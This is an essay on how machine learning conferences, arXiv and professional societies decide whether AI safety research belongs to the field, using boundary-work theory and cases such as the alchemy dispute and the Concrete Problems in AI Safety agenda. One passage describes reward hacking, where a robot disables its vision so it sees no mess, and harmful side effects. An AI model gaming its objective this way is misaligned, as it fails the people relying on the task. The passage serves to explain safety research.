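# How technical communities decided whether AI safety counts as real engineering

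## What was in dispute, and who had the power to settle it

Conference organizers, forum moderators, preprint server operators and professional societies have each had to decide whether research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to the technical field of machine learning, the branch of AI in which researchers build systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers usually call this work AI safety when they worry about serious harm from highly capable systems, and AI ethics when they worry about discrimination, loss of privacy or decisions that nobody is accountable for. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through a handful of large annual conferences, where their peers judge each submission. Most submissions report an algorithm, a proof or an experiment, and research on preventing harm is a smaller body of work.

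The decision is usually small and practical, such as whether to accept a paper. Suppose a conference receives one on how to test whether a language model will help a user plan a poisoning. It contains test questions, results for several models and two pages on who might get hurt, but no new learning method. One reviewer considers it a contribution to machine learning. Another thinks every paper should include a discussion of harm like this one, but sees little else of value in it. A third considers it off-topic and suggests a policy journal. All three may agree that the danger is real, but they disagree about what their field is for, and somebody has to settle the matter by a deadline.

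### Three senses of "counts"

People who argue over whether AI safety counts as real engineering may disagree about whether the field accepts it as a research topic, whether it is a criterion for judging every paper, or whether practitioners have a professional duty to ensure it.

In its 2026 call for papers, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists safety under "trustworthy machine learning", along with fairness, privacy and robustness, so authors can expect reviewers to judge a safety paper as research. ICML also requires every author, including one who proves a theorem about convex optimization, to add a statement of the work's potential broader impact. Authors who see nothing that needs special mention can meet this requirement by pasting in two stock sentences that ICML supplies.

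A duty applies to people and organizations whether or not they publish papers. IEEE (2021), the engineering society, moved toward such a duty with its standard 7000, which sets out processes an organization can use to account for ethical values from a system's first concept through its development. Such a standard is binding only when a law, a contract or an employer requires it.

A conference can grant one of these forms of recognition and withhold another. *Call For Papers 2026*, from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), lists neither safety nor ethics as a separate topic. The nearest entry is "Socio-technical aspects of AI", though the list is open-ended, so safety papers may still be submitted. Yet NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to complete a checklist that covers research ethics and societal impact. By contrast, the International Conference on Learning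 Representations (ICLR) lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as a topic but makes its ethics statement optional, though reviewers may still raise breaches of its code of ethics.

Any claim about when the field "accepted" safety needs to distinguish between requirements placed on all authors and the acceptance of safety research. The impact statements that NeurIPS began to require in 2020 gave every author a new task, but the requirement did not itself give safety researchers a place in the program.

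### The deciding bodies

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading general conferences in machine learning. Their organizers exercise power mainly through the call for papers, which describes what authors should submit, and the review form, which lists what reviewers should look for. ICLR keeps all submissions public, including those that reviewers reject, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only when the authors agree. Much of what outsiders can learn about reviewers' behavior therefore comes from ICLR.

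The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, holds an annual conference that covers AI more broadly. Its February 2027 meeting has three technical tracks: a main track, one on AI for social impact and one on AI alignment, the effort to make the goals and actions of AI systems fit human values. AAAI (2026) states that the alignment track should present its problems as "fundamental research questions on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". That goal suggests the organizers did not think the field already agreed. Reviewers on the track apply their own criteria, including relevance to alignment and engagement with earlier alignment work, and authors cannot transfer a paper between this track and the main one. The separate track makes it more likely that reviewers know the relevant literature. It also keeps alignment-track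 papers out of the main track, so publication there is weaker evidence that the general field accepts the work than publication at ICML would be.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. The call for papers for its 2026 meeting, *Main Conference*, lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" as separate areas. The machine learning conferences ICML and ICLR list safety and fairness together on one line.

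Two specialized venues date from 2018. FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and takes papers from law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, began as a small gathering beside the main AAAI conference. The program chairs of AIES (2025) recalled that the first meeting had 57 papers, at a time when AI ethics was "something of a niche topic" even within AI. Their successors describe AI systems as infrastructure that shapes government, work and social relations (AIES, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026). Researchers who submit to a specialized venue don't have to defend ethics as a subject, but they may still have to persuade a computer science department that the venue is a proper place to publish.

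ICML and NeurIPS have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view. ICML tells researchers to submit technical work without a real position to its main track. ACL accepts submissions that argue a position into the same program as other papers. A paper arguing that developers should not build a certain kind of system would therefore go to a separate track at ICML or NeurIPS, but would be an ordinary submission at ACL.

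Outside the conferences, moderators have this power. On online forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers often discuss new work before any journal sees it, they share it with readers. arXiv, the preprint server on which most machine learning papers first appear, does not peer-review submissions, but its volunteer moderators check them for scholarly interest and can decline them or move them to another category. Since October 2025, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on the server's blog, review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can be posted. The news site 404 Media reported that arXiv's staff attributed the rule to the hundreds of review articles they were receiving each month, which language models had made easy to produce. The rule is not about safety research, but an essay on AI risk must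 now satisfy a journal's or conference's reviewers before it can be posted in the computer science category.

ACM and IEEE are professional societies with members in industry and universities. Both write codes of ethics, and IEEE also writes technical standards. Neither decides what NeurIPS publishes or can stop a nonmember from working as an engineer, so their influence depends on which parts of their texts employers, courts and teachers choose to use.

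### How a conference reviews a paper

The 2026 rules of the NeurIPS main track show the usual order. Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, not counting references, appendices and the checklist. They also choose a contribution type: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. The organizers can reject a paper before review, known as desk rejection, if it breaks the formatting rules or is irrelevant to the conference. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and the organizers use the bids to assign papers.

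Each reviewer then writes a summary and a critique, marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The reviewer also notes whether the authors have adequately addressed limitations and possible negative effects on society, and can flag the paper for ethics review. An area chair, the senior reviewer responsible for the paper, reads the reviews and tells the authors what might change the outcome. The authors reply in writing but may not revise the paper. After a discussion with the authors and then one without them, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection and reviews the decisions with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who run the process, settle the difficult cases. In 2026 the process ran from May 6 to September 24.

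Other conferences arrange this differently. At ACL, a standing service called ACL Rolling Review collects the reviews, and the authors then commit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose chairs accept or reject it. On AAAI's main track, a paper can be rejected after two human reviews and an AI-generated one that carries no vote, and its authors get no chance to reply. This makes the outcome for a paper on an unfamiliar subject especially dependent on which reviewers it gets.

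A reviewer who doubts that safety is part of machine learning can usually act on that doubt without stating it, by giving a paper a low score for significance. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether the results will matter to the community and whether others are likely to build on them, and a reviewer who thinks the subject lies outside the field can honestly answer no. The organizers have tried to limit this by warning area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and by telling reviewers that originality does not require a new method, since new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. The imagined paper on poisoning advice has a good claim to originality under that rule.

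The NeurIPS organizers told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment "largely determines our program". An area chair may overrule even unanimous reviewers if the justification is as thorough as a full review.

Ethics reviewers have far less power. They comment on flagged papers but cannot reject them. In extreme cases, the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific merit. Ordinary reviewers have more direct influence than ethics reviewers, because the scoring guide allows the two highest overall scores only for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

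Acceptance matters so much because computer scientists treat conference papers roughly as other scholars treat journal articles. FAccT tells authors from other disciplines that computer science regards peer-reviewed proceedings as equal in rigor to journals, and it lets them present a paper without publishing it in full so that they can still send it to a law review. Committees that hire and promote computer scientists judge conference papers by the same standard, so a doctoral student whose subject the main conferences turn away has less to show them, however good the work is. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) points out that conferences also shape which research gets attention and legitimacy.

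### Where safety ends and ethics begins

The usual distinction between AI safety and AI ethics is useful, but people on the two sides disagree about where to draw it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. It defends a simple definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would accept that wording. In practice, the paper argues, researchers often apply a narrower concept, centered on catastrophic risks from future systems or on safety engineering, and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

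Under the broad definition, a conference that publishes many papers on fairness has already accepted AI safety, but under the narrow one it may have published no AI safety papers at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a field's boundaries affect whom its members read and work with, how they evaluate research, and whom the public and politicians regard as experts. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work together more closely. Their argument is about how people should use the term, so it cannot establish what a reviewer in 2018 or 2020 meant by it.

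Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, separated AI ethics from AI safety by institution. They used 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT to represent AI ethics. They could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier dataset and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They found that ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Both groups were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The method puts any safety paper published at FAccT in the ethics group, and such papers plausibly exist, since FAccT lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and value alignment among its topics.

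From 2018, ethics researchers had their own reviewers and proceedings, while safety researchers had to submit to general conferences or publish through laboratories, preprints and blogs.

Conference organizers also decide what counts, sometimes in a single sentence. FAccT excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. AAAI's alignment track asks for research on how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence. A theoretical paper on that question would fit AAAI's call but might well fall outside FAccT's, although FAccT welcomes foresight studies and so does not exclude all work about the future. Sociologists call setting such limits boundary work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it on both sides, in quarrels over who does "real" safety and who does "serious" ethics.

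### Timeline

- **2016:** Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda for the field.
- **2018:** FAccT and AIES hold their first meetings.
- **2020:** NeurIPS requires authors to include a broader impact statement.
- **2021:** NeurIPS adopts ethics guidelines and rejects one paper on ethical grounds.
- **2021:** IEEE publishes standard 7000 on ethical concerns in system design.
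- **2025:** AAAI includes a special track on AI alignment in its annual conference.
- **October 2025:** arXiv requires prior peer review for position papers and review articles in computer science.
- **2026:** The number of ICLR submissions with ethics flags reaches 1,100, by the count of Nishi and colleagues.

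## What the theory of boundary work predicts

Conference organizers who decide whether a safety paper belongs to machine learning face a small version of what philosophers call the problem of demarcation, the question of what separates science from other ways of gaining knowledge. Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be refutable in principle by evidence, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to norms such as organized skepticism. Critics found these features in activities that nobody calls science, or found them missing from scientists' daily work, and by the 1980s some dismissed the question.

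Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people routinely decide what counts as science. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. He proposed to study how they do this and what they gain by it. He defined boundary work as attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Science has many characteristics, and Gieryn argued that which ones a speaker selects depends on who the rival is and what the speaker wants.

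### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and gave public lectures there. Tyndall wanted more money for research and more science in the universities. The clergy stood in his way, since churches controlled much of education and claimed authority over natural events. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871 after national prayers, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to make one hospital the object of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers posed a different problem, because many people in Britain believed they had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists.

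Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he was distinguishing it from religion. He said that scientists improved the nation's material life and checked their theories against facts, while religion offered poetry and comfort. When he was distinguishing science from engineering, he described it as theoretical and pure. He told an audience in Glasgow in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience which conditions made good beer, but not why, so they could not explain why a batch went sour. Elsewhere he asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had, and argued that science was also worth pursuing as culture.

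Each description answered a particular opponent. If science was merely useful, the government could say, as Prime Minister William Gladstone often did, that the industrialists who profited from it should pay for it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, also had little interest in teaching a way to make money. Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. In Gieryn's account, tensions within science allow scientists to describe it in different ways, and their interests guide which description they use.

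Tyndall did not always win. In 1866 he began advising the Board of Trade on how to light lighthouses, but he lost the argument to engineers who already held high civil office, and he resigned in protest in 1882. Public money for civil research grew after his death, reaching £2 million by 1914, but Gieryn's evidence can't show how much of that growth Tyndall's speeches caused.

### Expansion, expulsion and autonomy

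Tyndall's campaign is a case of expansion, in which members of a profession claim territory that others hold. Gieryn called the second form monopolization in 1983. The name "expulsion" comes from his later work, as Lamont and Molnár explain in *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences* (2002). It applies when two rivals claim to be scientific and one tries to exclude the other.

Gieryn's example of expulsion is phrenology. Phrenologists believed that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. Anatomists and the philosopher William Hamilton objected that Combe's claims were too vague to test, that he made them for religious and political reasons, and that he appealed to popular opinion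 rather than to experts. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. When Hamilton's measurements of the cerebellum contradicted one of Combe's claims, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He failed to get the university's chair of logic or a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Researchers nevertheless adopted some phrenological ideas in physiological psychology.

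Phrenology was wrong, and several of the anatomists' objections to it were good. Their arguments were still boundary work because they also protected the anatomists' authority and careers. So even if machine learning reviewers kept safety research out for self-interested reasons, that would not show that the research deserved to get in.

The third form, protection of autonomy, appears in a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open American research. That August the Defense Department had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers scheduled for a meeting of optical engineers. The academy's panel argued that universities contribute little to such leaks because they do basic research, which transmits knowledge about nature rather than recipes for building hardware. It also argued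 that American technological leadership depends on this research, and hinted that the government should fund it better. Gieryn points out that the two arguments are compatible, since basic knowledge can become useful over time. But the panel separated basic from applied science when arguing against controls and blurred the distinction when arguing for support.

A machine learning researcher would be doing much the same by telling a funder that a method will transform medicine and telling an ethics reviewer that it is only mathematics. Expansion, another kind of boundary work, might involve researchers claiming a question that once belonged to lawyers or philosophers, for example by turning fairness into a quantity that an algorithm can optimize. In expulsion, they might class safety work as speculation or policy while adopting some of its methods under another name.

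None of Gieryn's cases involves a boundary between two specialties that both sides already accept as science. He wrote that boundary work is "no doubt useful" in such cases too, but gave no detailed example. Lamont and Molnár review later studies of such boundaries, including one of how scholars at Temple University and Harvard established African-American studies.

### Symbolic and social boundaries

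Lamont and Molnár also distinguish symbolic boundaries, which are the distinctions people make when they sort things into categories, from social boundaries, which are differences in who gets resources and opportunities. A symbolic boundary is necessary for a social one but not sufficient, because people must widely agree on a distinction before it constrains anyone.

A single reviewer who thinks that safety is not machine learning has drawn a symbolic boundary. If most reviewers agree, and students who work on safety cannot publish at the main conferences or find academic jobs, the boundary has become social. Evidence of social boundaries has to come from acceptances, grants and hiring, since essays and quarrels on social media are mainly evidence of symbolic ones.

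The history of nanotechnology shows how both kinds of boundary can move as money arrives. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) followed five communities in the field from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials were the core communities. At first they widened the definition of nanotechnology and welcomed new members, which brought in money and prestige. The money attracted entrepreneurs, service providers and university scientists, who began to describe themselves as part of the field, and some of them stretched the definition further. The core communities then saw a threat to their identity and access to funds, so they narrowed the definition and used it to challenge the newcomers' claims.

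Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied nearly the same period in the United States but gave a different account, placing futurists such as Eric Drexler at the edge of the field. These futurists had popularized the idea of intelligent, self-copying machines a few billionths of a meter in size. Scientists used the public interest this created, but redefined nanotechnology as any work at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometers, which covered a good deal of existing physics and chemistry. After the federal government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, scientists pushed the futurists to the margins. But because the scientists had built on a popular idea, they were also more exposed to intervention from outside science.

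The two studies suggest different futures for AI safety, where people worried about hypothetical machines also arrived before much of the funding. If Grodal is right, the founders will tighten the definition of the field once newcomers arrive for the grants. If Granqvist and Laurila are right, established scientists will take over the name and drop the founders' more speculative concerns. In both accounts, people argue more intensely over the definition when they have more to gain from belonging to the field.

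### Two laboratories that did "real AI"

AI researchers were drawing similar boundaries among themselves before safety became a prominent subject. Hoffman's *Thinking science with thinking machines* (2015) describes two AI laboratories that he observed from 2004 to 2007 in the same computer science department at a Midwestern American university. He sat in on more than 200 meetings and demonstrations and interviewed every member. Researchers in both laboratories wanted to do "real AI", and each group thought the other was not doing it.

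The group Hoffman calls the Deep Reasoning Group studied how computers could reason by analogy. Its members separated basic research from applications and gave the research priority, a practice he calls partitioning. In one project, they tested a program on problems from a mechanical aptitude exam for engineers. The program answered 70 percent correctly, but only when experienced laboratory members entered the drawings. The group still counted the project as a success because it had followed an experimental method and led to papers in respected venues.

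The laboratory treated another project as a cautionary tale, although it also led to publications. A graduate student had built software to teach middle-school pupils about cause and effect and had tried it in poorly resourced public schools. The laboratory's head said that the difficulties there "had nothing to do with the intellectual interests of our lab". The student thought those classrooms might be a harder and therefore better test of the science. Ethics researchers have a similar disagreement with colleagues who treat the setting where people use a system as separate from the technical problem.

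A few doors away, the Clever Minds Lab built search tools with companies. Its members often reversed the usual ranking by putting practice before theory, which Hoffman calls flipping. At other times they denied any difference between basic and applied work, which he calls collapsing. Yet researchers who rejected this boundary in conversation still used it when they had patents and a student's dissertation to protect. When a tool looked likely to make money, the laboratory sent it to a separate university unit with its own budget and staff.

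Hoffman thinks such distinctions are more than propaganda because they have consequences. One researcher regarded his project for the Air Force as basic research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for it, judged it too applied and ended the funding. Hoffman saw no neutral standard for deciding who was right.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a philosophical distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word to particular cases. Many researchers would accept a broad definition of AI safety, which is their manifest concept, but they often apply a narrower one in practice, which is their operative concept.

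A survey that asks researchers to define AI safety records their manifest concept, while their decisions about papers, grants and invitations come closer to showing their operative one. A gap between the two is not enough to establish boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because people may apply a word narrowly out of habit or because their teachers did. Gieryn's explanation also requires the narrower use to serve one of their goals.

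### Who writes about machine learning and society

Tao and Varshney (2021) applied the theory directly to machine learning in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*. They studied research on fairness, accountability and transparency, and projects that use AI for social good. Both are close to AI ethics, and the results provide little evidence about research on catastrophic risk.

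They downloaded arXiv's records in September 2020 and found 71,605 machine learning papers, of which 1,077 (1.5 percent) also carried the tag for "computers and society". The share was rising and had reached about 3.2 percent that month. They then sorted the 103,094 authors into those who had written only papers with the tag (1,904), only papers without it (99,460), or both (1,730). They used software to estimate each author's gender and race or ethnicity from their name.

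| Average score from names | No papers on society | Both kinds | Only papers on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.726 |
| Asian | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.266 |
| Black | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| Hispanic | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| White | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.566 |

Tao and Varshney had expected groups that are underrepresented in computer science to be more common among authors who write about society, and the figures for women and for Black and Hispanic authors fit. But white authors, who are overrepresented in the field, were also more common. The rise was steeper among white women than among white men, which Tao and Varshney take as support for their hypothesis. The differences for Black and Hispanic authors are small, and software that guesses ethnicity from names easily confuses Hispanic people with southern Europeans. Authors also choose their own tags, and someone who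 sees a fairness algorithm as ordinary machine learning may leave the society tag off, so the measure depends on where authors think the boundary lies.

Tao and Varshney used Merton's work on insiders and outsiders to interpret the pattern. A Black woman who studies discrimination by algorithms may be an insider to the problem, because she has experienced discrimination, and an outsider to computer science, where few people share her background. They expected a conflict over whether such experience is a valid source of knowledge in machine learning. Mainstream researchers might expel work on society from the field, or they might expand the field to include knowledge from lived experience. Tao and Varshney thought expansion was more likely in the long run, with backlashes along the way.

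A forecast that allows for both expulsion and expansion is hard to prove wrong, because it would fail only if the boundary stayed where it was and nobody argued about it. The arXiv data don't show which of the two will happen, because they cover who writes the papers, not how other researchers receive them. Tao and Varshney relied on two public disputes for evidence of how the papers were received.

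### The PULSE and "Stochastic Parrots" disputes

In June 2020 the code for PULSE, an algorithm that turns a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one, appeared on GitHub. People soon found that it often made Black, Hispanic and Asian faces look white. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that this happened because the training data consisted mainly of pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had given with Emily Denton and asked him to listen to people from marginalized communities.

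Tao and Varshney see Gebru's appeal as an attempt at expansion, and think LeCun's comment typifies a view of the field that excludes lived experience. The tweets they quote support the first reading better than the second. LeCun made a causal claim about one system, which another researcher could test by retraining it. Gebru objected to treating such a cause as a full account of the harm. Both could be right, and Tao and Varshney note that Gebru and colleagues had themselves warned in a paper that models can reproduce biases in their data. LeCun also discussed the bias as a machine learning problem, which is hard to read as placing the subject outside the field. But his explanation does attribute the problem to the data rather than to the people who choose the data and release the system, and Gebru said she was tired of that framing.

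The dispute at Google had more serious consequences. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors included Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, criticized large language models and was due to appear at FAccT. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed, and Gebru was reluctant to do either. She left the company in December 2020. Tao and Varshney write that two senior figures at Google, Jeff Dean and Megan Kacholia, dismissed her, but Google maintained that she had resigned.

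Tao and Varshney report that Dean and Kacholia objected that the paper adopted a decolonial perspective, which examines how dominant groups impose their views, at the expense of technical analysis. Dean and Kacholia also wanted the paper to discuss methods for reducing bias. Bender answered on Twitter that calling such scholarship "political" and "non-scientific" was gatekeeping that kept science for the privileged. Tao and Varshney class the episode as expulsion.

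Their classification treats two objections as one. A reviewer in any field may complain that a paper describes a problem and leaves out known remedies, and authors can answer by adding the missing work or explaining why it doesn't help. An objection to the perspective itself much more closely resembles what the anatomists did to Combe. Google was also an employer with its own language models to build, so it had a commercial reason to keep its name off the paper, whatever its managers thought about the limits of science. FAccT published the paper in 2021. Gieryn's third form fits the case at least as well as expulsion does, since Lamont and Molnár include corporate managers among the outsiders from whom scientists defend their autonomy.

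### What would count against the theory

Almost any remark about what machine learning is can be read as boundary work after the fact, so the explanation is useful only if some evidence could count against it. In Gieryn's account, Tyndall's description of science changed with the situation, so it would count against the theory if machine learning researchers described their field in the same way to funders, regulators and safety researchers. If reviewers reject safety papers for lacking a new method, and reject other papers just as often for the same reason, a general standard explains the rejections. It would also count against the theory if people with nothing to gain drew the boundary in the same place as people whose grants or reputations depended on it.

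Other explanations could account for a change in the standing of safety research without any boundary work.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Safety papers multiply after grants and jobs appear, mainly on topics that funders name | The growth comes first, or is as fast where there is no new money |
| Policy demand | Conferences add safety topics after governments ask for tests, standards or advice | Conferences add them well before governments show interest |
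| Changed AI systems | Experimental safety papers gain acceptance once systems show the behavior in question, while speculative papers do not | Acceptance changes although the systems and the research methods have not |

Funding is the hardest of these to separate from boundary work, because Gieryn treats money as one of the things scientists draw boundaries to obtain. The order of events can help tell them apart. In Hoffman's study, DARPA applied its own idea of basic research and a project ended, regardless of what the researcher called it. In Grodal's study, people redefined a field to share in its money. A rise in safety papers after new grants would fit either account, but only Grodal's requires that researchers also change how they define safety.

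Demand from policymakers can likewise depend on where the field's boundary has already been drawn. Officials who want advice on AI safety will ask the people they consider experts, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's boundaries help determine who those people are. A government's request may then give more standing to researchers who already had some.

Changes in AI systems are the simplest explanation, and sociologists have probably paid it too little attention. Lamont and Molnár contrast Gieryn, who stresses how freely people can interpret a boundary, with Andrew Abbott, who studied how professions compete for particular tasks and put more weight on the objective character of the work. Testing whether a language model will help a user plan a poisoning requires a model capable of giving such help. Before such models existed, a researcher worried about this danger could offer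 mainly arguments, and a reviewer who wanted experiments had an honest reason to reject the paper. The same reviewer could accept a later paper without changing their view of what machine learning is.

This explanation accounts for changes over time better than for differences between institutions in a single year. AAAI's alignment track and FAccT set different limits on speculative work in 2026, although their organizers can observe the same AI systems.

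## Research agendas that turned safety and ethics into technical problems

Researchers who want a field to take up a new subject often publish an agenda, a paper that lists open problems and explains why the field should solve them. Such papers show which arguments their writers expected to persuade colleagues, but not whether those arguments succeeded. Machine learning researchers were a difficult audience because they still disagreed about whether their own work was science, engineering or something less respectable.

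### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a paper he and Ben Recht had published there ten years earlier. In his speech he compared machine learning to alchemy. He said alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glassmaking but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos, but he worried that researchers were working the same way on systems for health care and public debate.

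In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, noting that machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked well in practice, because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge. The methods researchers had preferred, he wrote, included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award.

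In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that the problem was teaching, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could follow. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that they used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments, like those physicists run to explain a complex system. They also conceded that one of their examples was weak. They had used a failed training run to show that a standard algorithm was unstable, but a colleague traced the failure to a bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

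Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, told VentureBeat that LeCun's historical examples do not apply to large language models. An engineer can dam a stream or a river using the same well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. The steam engine, however, supports LeCun's point, since people built it before they had the physics.

Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments, and LeCun wanted methods that worked. Neither standard helped a researcher who had only a carefully argued worry. But Rahimi and Recht also said that work on ethics, fairness, safety and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) was as important as their own cause.

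### From a broken vase to a test

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already addressed this audience. Written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, it presented safety as a matter of accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Public discussion had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

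| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the job | Disables its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check the true objective often | Must tell candy wrappers from lost phones with little help |
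| Safe exploration | Trial and error includes harmful trials | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses its office habits on a factory floor |

Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. It earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The straight path takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 7. The robot scores 5 on the straight path and 3 on the detour, so a learning algorithm that works well will teach it to break the vase. The designer could subtract 3 points for a broken vase, but would also need a penalty for every socket, wall and cable in the building.

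Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing change in general. The simplest penalty is *d*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. A robot trained this way would resist every change, whoever caused it, so if someone put a cup on the table, the robot would have a reason to take it away. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then penalized for the broken vase but not for the cup, which would have been there anyway. But suddenly doing nothing may itself be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box, and the designer still has to decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant change.

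"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment in which a robot performs a simple task in a toy world full of vases. The researcher rearranges the vases at random for each trial and tests whether the robot learns to avoid them without explicit instructions. Counting the broken vases turns the worry that a machine will wreck things its designers forgot to mention into something researchers can measure.

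Researchers soon built tests of this kind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments from 2017. The agent must get from one place to another without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state. It learns from one score, but the researchers grade it on another that it never sees and that accounts for the damage.

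Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as a robot's incomplete view of the office it is supposed to clean, and that a solution might transfer from one task to many others. They were answering an objection they had raised themselves, that a bad objective is one designer's mistake and not the field's concern. Machine learning researchers value methods that generalize, so this was also an argument for treating safety as part of their field.

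Other specialists adopted the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies all five problems to programs that improve by a process modeled on natural selection. It points out that side effects are often impossible in that field's experiments because the robots have nothing important to damage. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls the 2016 paper a landmark but keeps the older view of AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Amodei and colleagues had kept that subject in the background.

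### Fairness as a formula

Researchers who studied discrimination had a real case to work on. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true.

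Northpointe's defense is closely related to a property called calibration. Let *S* be the score, *R* the person's group (*b* or *w*), and *Y* = 1 if the person reoffends. In Chouldechova's definition, a score is well calibrated if, for every value *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *b*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *w*).

This means people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. ProPublica objected to the tool's error rates. The tool was more likely to wrongly label a Black defendant high risk, and more likely to miss a white defendant who went on to reoffend.

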